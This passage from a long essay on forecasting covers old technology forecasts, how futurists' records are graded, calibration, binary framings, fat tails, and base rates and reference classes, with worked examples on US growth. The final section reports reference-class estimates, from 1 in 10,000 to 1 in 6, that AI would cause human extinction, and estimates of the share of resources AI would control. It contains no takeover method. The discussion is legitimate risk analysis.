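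The technologies whose costs fell fastest also had the largest surprises, so a steeper trend makes future costs less certain. The study covers costs, which are a poor guide to how many people will buy a product or what they will do with it.

### How old forecasts turned out

Past forecasts provide another test of the four features. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast on Kahn and Wiener's list independently, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, which meant that the innovation had appeared by 2000.

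About 45% of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computers and communications equipment were steadily becoming more capable and less expensive, and the lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements.

This fits the idea that predicting a trend will continue is safer than predicting an invention, but it is only one list, and the explanation came after the results were known. Broad wording may also have helped, since "pervasive business use of computers" would have been right in many possible versions of 2000. The judges also disagreed widely about how many of the 100 forecasts had come true, and agreed least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

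*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was larger and covered more subjects. It drew on 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, for forecasts made at least ten years ahead, of which 435 could be checked. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so an event forecast ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. By this standard, 35% succeeded. The table shows the five forecasting methods with more than a few forecasts each.

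| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Trend forecasts succeeded most often and expert opinion least often, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute (see the last column). The table therefore can't show whether experts in general forecast poorly or only that report did. Success rates also varied widely between documents that used the same method. One set of numerical trend forecasts, by the US space agency NASA, succeeded 68% of the time, and another, by the UN's food agency, only 20%.

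Longer forecasts succeeded about as often as shorter ones, but with larger errors. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The margin for error grew with the length of the forecast, so a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

Many forecasts failed because their dates were wrong. Mullins set aside twelve extreme misses, which left 423 forecasts. Of these, 236 came true at some point, but only 152 did so within the margin. The other 84, a fifth of the total, had the wrong date and were about as likely to be too early as too late.

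A prediction is harder when more people must change what they do for it to come true. Economic forecasts fit this pattern, with the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology. Population forecasts had the highest rate, at 41%, although they also depend on millions of decisions. Populations are easier to predict because they change slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born.

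Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Expert opinion did slightly worse than that, so the evidence doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. The statistical test checked only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also doubted the guessing benchmark. In his Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasting, he concludes that we can learn much less from old forecasts than he had hoped, partly because of vague wording and missing probabilities. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

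It's also hard to tell whether a given success rate is impressive, because nobody asked a comparison group about the same events or recorded a simple projection to compare it with. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since they didn't plan to check the results. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so it's unclear why one method does better than another. Today's forecasters may have training that the earlier ones lacked, so the old success rates may not apply to them.

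### How strictly to grade a futurist

Without a benchmark, people can look at similar records and reach opposite conclusions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky examined whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He asked Arb Research to collect non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction, so their fame didn't depend on having been right. Arb graded each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky left out the in-between group when calculating success rates for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

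The first three columns of figures below follow his method, and the final column counts every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Effects on economy or culture | All, graded strictly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 32% | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 19% | 28% |

All three writers did better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy or culture. This further supports the idea that predictions get harder once they depend on people outside the laboratory. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use phone screens to read documents. He thought Heinlein's record was bad, with only one success among 17 difficult predictions. Overall he called the results "fine",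 good enough that people should take careful forecasts about AI seriously.

A software engineer graded a different group, taken from a Wikipedia list of futurists, and thought their record was terrible. Among those whose predictions were definite enough to score, the best got 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, although an admirer had credited him with 86%. The engineer read each prediction literally and counted near misses as wrong. He didn't grade statements that something "may" happen, or many statements that an existing trend would grow. Leaving out statements about existing trends lowers the score, because they are among the safest predictions.

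Grading the same predictions by two standards shows the effect of strictness most clearly. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry. The same engineer gave them 4.5 points out of nine when judging them as written, but between seven and eight when getting the general direction right was enough.

How one combines ratings can affect a forecaster's measured accuracy as much as the ratings themselves. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". If one first averages the ratings for each prediction, only 3% of the predictions come out as true and about 30% as false. Both shares are lower because averaging moves a prediction towards the middle of the scale whenever the raters disagree.

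The two critics disagree more about what deserves credit than about what happened. It is reasonable to give credit for near misses when judging whether Asimov's picture of 2014 was useful, but not when deciding whether to bet on a particular claim. Neither way of grading shows whether Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were overconfident, since they gave no probabilities.

### Close to certainty

Kahn and Wiener did call their 100 innovations very likely. They wrote that for each one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean only that they thought most of the innovations had good prospects, but Muehlhauser takes it to mean that they expected 90–95% of them to arrive. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities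 of up to 83%. They must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that.

Only about 45 of the 100 predictions came true. Someone who had given each one a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each one a 50% chance.

People can do far better with practice and feedback. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The forecasts came from three years of the same US intelligence tournaments that supplied the data on rounded probabilities. On average the forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and those who were trained and worked in teams by 1%. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year.

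The remaining overconfidence was greatest among the most confident forecasts, where small errors matter most. If events given a 98% chance happen 95% of the time, the forecaster is off by only three points, but failures are two and a half times as common as expected. The forecasters also had unusually good conditions, with precise questions, regular scoring and answers that arrived fairly soon. Most people who make predictions about technology have none of these advantages.

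Near-certain forecasts also go wrong because the reasoning behind them can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks solid but has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

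In some kinds of work, serious flaws occur more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Not all such errors would change a conclusion, but an argument can fail in its background theory, in how it applies that theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

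The same reasoning lowers probabilities that are very close to 100%. Suppose the trend in software test scores makes an increase next year 99.9% likely if the argument from the trend is sound. There might be a 5% chance that it isn't, perhaps because the test turns out to be faulty, as both versions of SWE-bench did. If scores would still rise 60% of the time in that case, the overall probability is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 98%. More evidence for the trend would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the doubt comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound.

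A second argument for the same conclusion would help more, provided that it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, because the conclusion would then be less likely to rest on a mistake. Higher scores on another software test would add some evidence, but less if the same company had written both tests or if the answers to both had leaked into the models' training data.

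## What yes-or-no framings leave out

The word "binary" can describe a question, a belief or a debate. A binary question, such as whether US growth will exceed 5% in 2030, has two possible answers. Someone with a binary belief treats a claim as simply true or false. A debate becomes binary when people sort one another into two camps, such as those who think AI is hype and those who think it is a revolution.

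Yes-or-no questions are harmless in themselves, because a forecaster can answer them with any probability from 0% to 100%. But that probability is lost when people reduce their beliefs to yes or no, or divide a debate into two camps. Someone who gives an AI-driven boom a 30% chance doesn't fit either camp, and many economists seem to be in a similar position. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how far AI would progress by 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

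Sorting people into camps also merges forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of its economic effect. Neither "believer" nor "sceptic" describes someone who expects AI models to be able to do most office tasks by 2030 but expects ordinary economic growth.

### Counting sides instead of weighing evidence

People may find two camps appealing partly because of how they summarise evidence. *The Binary Bias*, which reports six studies by the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, describes a tendency to divide continuous data into two groups and compare how many items fall in each.

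The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one study with 605 participants. Each participant read 17 claims on a single topic. One claim might be that scientists had found a new medication made hunger two times more likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then chose the rating that best matched their overall impression.

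Fisher and Keil calculated an imbalance score, the number of positive claims minus the number of negative ones. The score counts a fourfold effect the same as a twofold one. Participants' ratings tended to follow this score, though the first claim they read also influenced their ratings.

Counting the studies for and against can be misleading. Suppose ten studies measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Seven find that it makes them 2% faster, and three find that it makes them 20% slower. The count favours AI by seven to three, but the average effect is a slowdown of 4.6%.

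The same bias appeared when participants looked at bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when they judged menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide output. *Seeing Stars*, a related paper on customer ratings, reports that people separate good ratings from bad ones but don't distinguish enough between four stars and five. Fisher and Keil suspect the habit is a shortcut for handling a lot of information quickly. It works well enough when all the evidence is about equally strong. None of these tasks involved forecasting technology, so they are only indirect evidence about how people argue over AI.

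### Treating the likelier outcome as certain

People also ignore probabilities that they have just read. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) told participants that a foreign government had a 70% chance of increasing public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. They also said whether each policy was likely to make the US stock market rise, and asked participants to predict where the market would be in three months. The table shows the average predictions.

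| If spending rises (70%) | If spending falls (30%) | Predicted change in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Market unlikely to rise | Market unlikely to rise | +0.33% |
| Market likely to rise | Market unlikely to rise | +3.57% |
| Market unlikely to rise | Market likely to rise | +0.37% |

The last two rows show that participants paid close attention to what would happen after the more likely policy and almost none to what would happen after the less likely one. If they had weighted the 30% chance properly, the last figure would have been about 1.75%.

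Participants also largely ignored the less likely policy in an earlier experiment, which asked for the probability that the market would rise. Ignoring it would make sense if they were naming the single most likely result, but not if they were estimating a probability. Their average answer was 29% when neither policy was likely to lift the market and 30% when only the less likely policy was. Based on their own estimates of how likely each policy was, the second figure should have been about 38%. Investing experience made no difference.

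In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) found the same pattern in eight studies outside finance. Participants agreed that the less plausible of two explanations might be true, then made predictions as if it were false. They probably did this because people find it hard to imagine several possible worlds at once.

Rounding likely events up to "yes" is especially damaging in a conditional forecast with several steps. Someone who rounds up three 70% steps will think the conclusion is certain, when its probability is only about 34%.

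People think of some beliefs as probabilities and others as simply true. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to classify 20 of their own beliefs as either simply true or true with some probability. On average, the students classified about nine of the 20 as probabilistic, and they did so more often for scientific beliefs than for political, moral or religious ones. Two people can both be 80% sure that nuclear power is safe even if only one of them thinks of that belief as a probability.

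In two later samples of the American public, people were more willing to admit they might be wrong about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities, even after the researchers controlled for how confident people were. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that stating probabilities makes anyone more open-minded.

### Judging a forecast by one outcome

Someone who hears "30%" as "no" will think the forecaster was wrong if the event happens. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with identifying this error of judging a forecast only by which side of 50% it was on. If a forecaster's 30% predictions never came true, that would be a reason to distrust the forecaster.

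A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecast was better, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 30% chance, another gave it 60%, and we had no reason to prefer either forecast. If the event happens, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the 60% forecast, which is a reason to lean towards it but not to dismiss the other.

Suppose the two forecasters gave probabilities of 60% and 30% for each of 20 separate events, and 12 of them happened. The odds in favour of the 60% forecasts would be about 47 to 1. If the true chance had been 30% each time, 12 or more events would have happened in only about one in 200 such sets of 20.

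This calculation assumes that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts about AI might all depend on whether models keep improving at their current rate, and an unexpected slowdown could make most of them miss in the same direction. We would then learn much less from them than from twenty unrelated forecasts.

A single outcome is also stronger evidence about a forecaster when the forecast was extreme. If somebody gave an event a 1% chance and it happened, the outcome favours a rival who gave it 30% by 30 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to lose confidence in a forecaster when one event they called "almost impossible" happens, but not when one they called "unlikely" does.

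### What a threshold hides

If the question is whether growth will exceed 5%, growth of 5.1% and 15% both count as yes, while growth of 4.9% and a deep recession both count as no. The probability also depends heavily on the threshold, even if the forecaster's view of the economy doesn't change.

The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected US growth to average 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. When the researchers combined the economists' individual forecasts, 80% of the probability lay between 0.73% and 4.56%. A normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points has about the same width. The middle column of the table shows this curve's probabilities for different thresholds.

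| Average growth above | Normal curve | Normal curve plus a 2% chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 38% |
| 4% | 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | about 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 160 |

A journalist could use the same forecast to report a 37% chance of fast growth or a 5% chance, depending on whether "fast" means more than 3% or more than 5%. A yes-or-no question can also miss a change in the forecast. If the economists raised their central forecast from 2.5% to 3.5%, the chance of growth above 5% would rise from 5% to about 16%. The chance of growth above 10% would still be below one in 100,000, so someone who followed only that probability would not notice the change.

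The figure of one in four million should not be taken literally, because it comes from assuming that growth follows a normal curve, which gives almost no probability to values far from the average. Some experts in the survey forecast growth well above 10%.

For the last column, I simply assumed a 2% chance of an AI boom in which growth averages about 8%, give or take 4 percentage points.

The two forecasts barely differ at 3%, 4% or 5% growth, so years of ordinary growth figures could hardly show which is better. At 10%, they differ by a factor of more than 25,000. A forecaster can't work out the chance of 10% growth from the shape of the curve, and has to consider what could cause it.

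### The odds of an event and the size of its consequences

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) with Tetlock. The paper separates yes-or-no predictions from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on how much happens. A prediction that a company will make a profit is correct whether it makes one dollar or ten billion. Before 1914 a few people foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people.

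*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who says that the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. The two positions are consistent if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but the average change is a fall of 1.2%.

A person or firm can also be right that something will happen and still lose money by misjudging how severe it will be. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley correctly expected a crisis and tried to protect itself against a collapse in property prices. It lost $10 billion because its position would gain from a mild fall but lose from a severe one.

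Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the difference as a formula. For losses above some threshold *K*,

expected loss = *K* × P(loss > *K*) + the sum of P(loss > *x*) for every *x* above *K*

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion. If every such loss were exactly $1 billion, these losses would contribute $10 million to the expected loss. The amounts above $1 billion add to that. If losses follow a normal curve centred on zero, they add only about $1.5 million. But some quantities have fat tails, which means that rare, enormous values make up much of the total. If losses follow the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, the amounts above $1 billion add about $62 million. The expected loss from losses over $1 billion is then about six times as large as under the normal curve, although the answer to the yes-or-no question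 is 1% in both cases.

A larger success can also be a less likely one. One start-up may be less likely to succeed than another but worth far more if it does, so an investor who considers only the chance of success will tend to choose the wrong companies.

### The case for yes-or-no questions

Forecasting tournaments mostly use binary questions because they leave little to argue about once the answer is known. Organisers can score everyone the same way and quickly give them feedback, so contests like the one in Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), *Forecasting Tournaments*, can show which people and methods produce more accurate probabilities.

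Many decisions are also yes or no, such as whether a company signs a ten-year lease on a data centre. A threshold is most useful when somebody would act differently on either side of it. For example, if a pension fund can meet its obligations only when growth averages at least 3%, its trustees need to know the chance that growth will reach that level.

Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that could not measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure them. The organisers wanted to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, and chose events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening.

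They also argued that forecasters should try to tell real threats from false ones, while policymakers should decide how many false alarms they can accept. By a rough estimate, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats will also raise alarms about 16% of the false ones, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasts therefore help policymakers whether they accept many false alarms or few.

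Tetlock and his co-authors concede that training will probably improve forecasts less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point it stops helping. But they think Taleb's side has a problem too, because anyone can invent a story in which a new technology causes a disaster, and no government can act on every such story. Deciding which ones to ignore requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody states it.

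Taleb and colleagues countered that skill at predicting the odds of an event gives no information about its size when the distribution has fat tails. They also asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

A good record on binary questions doesn't show skill at judging how large an event's effects will be, but the odds can still be useful. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic the next year had risen from 1% to 10%. Unless the likely severity fell at the same time, the expected harm would have risen tenfold, which could justify a great deal of preparation.

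### Asking for more than one number

Forecasters can partly remedy this problem by answering several binary questions instead of one, each about a higher threshold. The second term in the formula for expected loss consists of the probabilities of passing such thresholds, so forecasters can use their answers to estimate it. Matching an open-ended exposure exactly would take infinitely many questions, as Taleb points out, but a few are much better than one.

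Tetlock used a simple version of this approach in an earlier study that ran for almost 20 years. *Expert Political Judgment*, his book on that study, gives the example of asking experts to divide their confidence among growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. The normal curve in the earlier growth example would put roughly 30%, 40% and 30% on these bands.

More thresholds also make scoring more informative. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance to growth above 5%, and growth turns out to be 4.5%. They get the same Brier score on that question, 0.0025. But the first gave a 37% chance to growth above 3% and a 16% chance to growth above 4%, while the second gave 80% and 34%. Averaged over all three questions, their scores are 0.37 and 0.16, so the second forecaster, who expected faster growth, did much better. The continuous ranked probability score extends this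 to every possible threshold by adding up the Brier scores for all of them.

Karger and colleagues instead asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth. These three percentiles reveal little about the most extreme outcomes, and the researchers capped growth at 10% when combining the answers so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate. Forecasts of growth above 10% therefore need a separate question.

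The Brier score is poorly suited to such a question because it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If growth did pass 10%, a forecaster who had given it one chance in four million would score about 1.00, and one who had given it one chance in 160 would score 0.99. For rare events, Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the two forecasters' penalties would be about 15.2 and 5.1.

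The same approach works for dates, because a deadline is also a threshold. A forecaster might give an AI milestone a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. If a report said only that this person "doesn't expect it by 2030", readers couldn't distinguish them from someone who gives it a 2% chance by then.

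Asking about several dates can also expose careless answers. A participant in an Edge discussion noted that ordinary forecasters had trouble distinguishing the chance that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, would fall within six months from the chance that he would fall within twelve. If the risk is steady, a 20% chance over six months implies a 36% chance over a year. Someone who answers 20% for both implies that Assad had no chance of falling in the second six months.

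## Base rates and the choice of reference class

Suppose a hospital plans to install an AI system in its radiology department within nine months. The managers may have listed the steps, estimated how long each will take and added up the times, which psychologists call the inside view. They could also have asked how long other hospitals took to install similar systems, which psychologists call the outside view. If most of the other hospitals took 18 months, the managers should start from 18 months and then adjust for anything unusual about their own project.

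The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, for people of equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". One reason is that plans leave out delays nobody thought of, while records of finished projects include them. Freitas-Groff quotes the passage in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and adds another reason. People tend to start with a number and adjust it, so it helps if that number comes from similar events.

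### What an hour of training did

The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the US intelligence tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes its results over four yearly tournaments. The team randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to the hour-long course that reduced overconfidence. Each year the volunteers chose which questions to answer from a set of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

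The course taught volunteers to find a class of comparable events, start from its base rate and update the forecast on new evidence according to how informative it was. It also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models and recognising common biases. Trained volunteers had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four tournaments, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% respectively.

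It isn't clear how much of this gain came from reference classes. In the first year the team also tested a course that taught people to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11%, about as much as the course that stressed base rates. The team then merged the two courses, so the later experiments measured only their combined effect.

In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used in a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically clear link to better scores. Volunteers ticked that box for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, and they chose when to do so. Careful forecasters may be more likely to look for a base rate, or people may use one mainly when a good one is available.

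Chang and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring base rates with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. US intelligence agencies were highly confident that it did, but they never discussed in their assessments how common such weapons were. About 13% of all countries (26 of 194) had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East (3 of 18).

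These figures couldn't settle whether Iraq had the weapons, but they show how strong the other evidence needed to be. A base rate of 17% means odds of about 1 to 5. To raise that probability to 95%, an analyst would need evidence about 95 times as likely if Iraq had them as if it did not.

### The reference class problem

An analyst could have replied that Iraq was not a typical country, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. Countries with that history were presumably more likely than others to have such weapons in 2003. Iraq belonged to this group, to the countries of the Middle East and to all the countries of the world, and each of these reference classes would give a different base rate.

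Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three attendees were Canadian, and two of them paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the Scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians.

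(Taken literally, the numbers prove that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid but only ten people did, so someone who paid was both, and only Alfred was. With 11 payers instead of 10, the puzzle works.)

Using the narrowest class that fits Alfred doesn't solve the problem, because that class contains only Alfred and so has no record to consult. Most cases in a broad class are not much like the one at hand, but narrowing the class to similar cases leaves too few to give a reliable frequency. Narrowing also doesn't tell us whether to prefer the Scouts or the Canadians, since neither group is a subset of the other.

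The problem is most obvious on the frequency reading, where a probability is a proportion of some group. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whose definition Roth and Tolbert adapt, argued that every useful interpretation of probability has a version of the problem. On the propensity reading, we have to say which kind of situation has the tendency, because "an advanced economy" may have a different tendency to grow by 4% than "an advanced economy with an ageing population". On the logical reading, where probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim, the probability depends on what we include in the evidence.

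If a probability is a degree of belief, people can be 30% sure of something without naming a reference class. But consistency among their beliefs doesn't by itself make that number a good guide to action. If we also ask beliefs to match frequencies, as Ramsey did, we again have to choose a reference class.

Hájek thought part of the problem disappears if we treat every probability as conditional. The chance that Alfred paid given that he is a Scout and the chance that he paid given that he is Canadian are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek accepted that the practical problem remains, because someone who has to bet on whether Alfred paid still needs to know which probability to use.

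### Making thousands of predictions

Roth and Tolbert agree that statistics alone can't settle Alfred's case. They argue that things are better when a model makes predictions about many people. Imagine a hospital with two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Both have passed every check so far, yet they often disagree. The hospital can proceed as follows:

1. Find the patients for whom the two estimates differ by more than, say, five percentage points.
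2. Separate those to whom model A gives the higher probability from those to whom model B does.
3. For the larger of these groups, compare each model's average estimate with the share of patients who were readmitted.
4. Correct whichever model is wrong, and repeat.

Two models can't both be right about a group when their average predictions for it are far apart. If model A's predictions average 40%, model B's average 20%, and 22% of the patients come back, then model A needs correcting. Each correction lowers a model's Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, leaving two models that rarely differ by much. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that about 34,000 patient records could bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

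The models may still disagree about a particular patient. The method also needs thousands of outcomes. A hospital has that many, but a forecaster of American growth has only 15 separate five-year periods since 1950.

### Reference classes for 4% growth

The claim that US growth will average above 4% over the next five years means that output in 2031 will be more than 21.7% higher than in 2026, because 4% annual growth compounds to 21.7% over five years.

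FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* gives Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures for each year from 1929 to 2025. The table counts how many five-year periods had growth above 4%. A new period starts each year, so periods such as 1950–55 and 1951–56 overlap.

| Reference class | Five-year periods | Average above 4% | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All periods since 1947 | 74 | 15 | 20% |
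| Within the boom of 1950–73 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Starting in 1973 or later | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| Starting in the 1990s, as computers and the internet spread | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Starting in 2000 or later | 21 | 0 | 0% |

A forecaster could defend any of these, and the answers run from 0% to 42%. The counts are also less reliable than they look, because neighbouring five-year periods share four years. If the periods don't overlap, the frequency since the late 1940s depends on the starting year. Starting in 1948 gives four successes in 15 periods (27%), and starting in 1951 gives one in 14 (7%).

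Later revisions are a smaller worry. After FRED's table was last updated, BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced changes to the figures from 2021 onwards. But the fastest period since 2000 averaged 3.3%, so a small revision would not take it past 4%.

The postwar boom is the most favourable reference class. Growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, yet fewer than half of the five-year periods within the boom passed 4%. Of the eight that did, seven began between 1958 and 1964. Karger and colleagues point out that the population was growing faster then than it is now, which makes those years a less suitable comparison.

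Karger and colleagues use a baseline growth rate of 2.39% for recent years. FRED's figures give about the same rate for 2019 to 2024, but 3.3% for 2020 to 2025. Moving the period one year later adds almost a percentage point because growth is then measured from the pandemic slump and includes the recovery.

Someone who thinks AI will be a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, might prefer to look at growth during the spread of earlier ones. The official figures show little about electricity because they begin in 1929, just before the Great Depression. The remaining case is computing. Growth averaged 4.0% from 1994 to 1999, just enough to meet the threshold, and 4.3% from 1995 to 2000.

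Only part of that growth came from computers. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Adding 0.65 to a recent growth rate of 2.4% gives about 3%. For growth to reach 4% if nothing else changed, AI would have to add about 1.6 points a year, roughly two and a half times as much as that boom did.

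The late 1990s are also a favourable comparison because the economic benefits of computing appeared then, decades after companies began buying computers. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues said such lags were common, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. If AI follows the same course, the next five years may be more like the 1970s or 1980s than the late 1990s.

The claim that growth will be above 5% in 2030 has the same problem. According to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of the official yearly growth rates, growth was above 5% in 14 of the 78 years from 1947 to 2024. That is a base rate of 18%, but 13 of those years came before 1985. In the 40 years from 1985 to 2024, growth passed 5% only in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, which gives a base rate of 2.5%. A forecast that gives the claim a 5% probability lies between the two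 base rates and is much closer to the recent one.

### Reference classes for extinction

The reference classes for growth at least contain the same kind of event as the one being predicted. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons with other events provide no evidence. Freitas-Groff made such comparisons anyway, as a starting point for people to adjust. They are used to estimate the probability that AI that is more capable than humans in general would cause human extinction within 50 years. The table shows five of the reference classes.

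| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a much more intelligent one appeared | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

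Each reference class has strengths and weaknesses. The comparison with species is common in arguments about AI, and those arguments are often about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. But humans wiped out other species by biological means, such as hunting, that may have little to do with AI. We have real data on asteroids and supernovas, but they don't pursue goals, and an AI might. A car recall is much less serious than a catastrophe.

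The figures for inventions show how much depends on the way one counts. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, which would imply that it can't happen. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that turns *k* events in *n* cases into a probability of

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

For 81 threatening inventions and no extinctions, this gives 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into about seven broad categories gives about 6%, which is ten times as high even though the history is the same.

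The method of averaging also affects the result. The table uses ordinary averages, which a few high figures can raise substantially. A geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root, so very low figures pull it down. For 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. For the species class, using a geometric mean lowers the result from 6.7% to 0.5%.

Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of about 1,700 times, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control were higher and varied less, from 5% to 60%.

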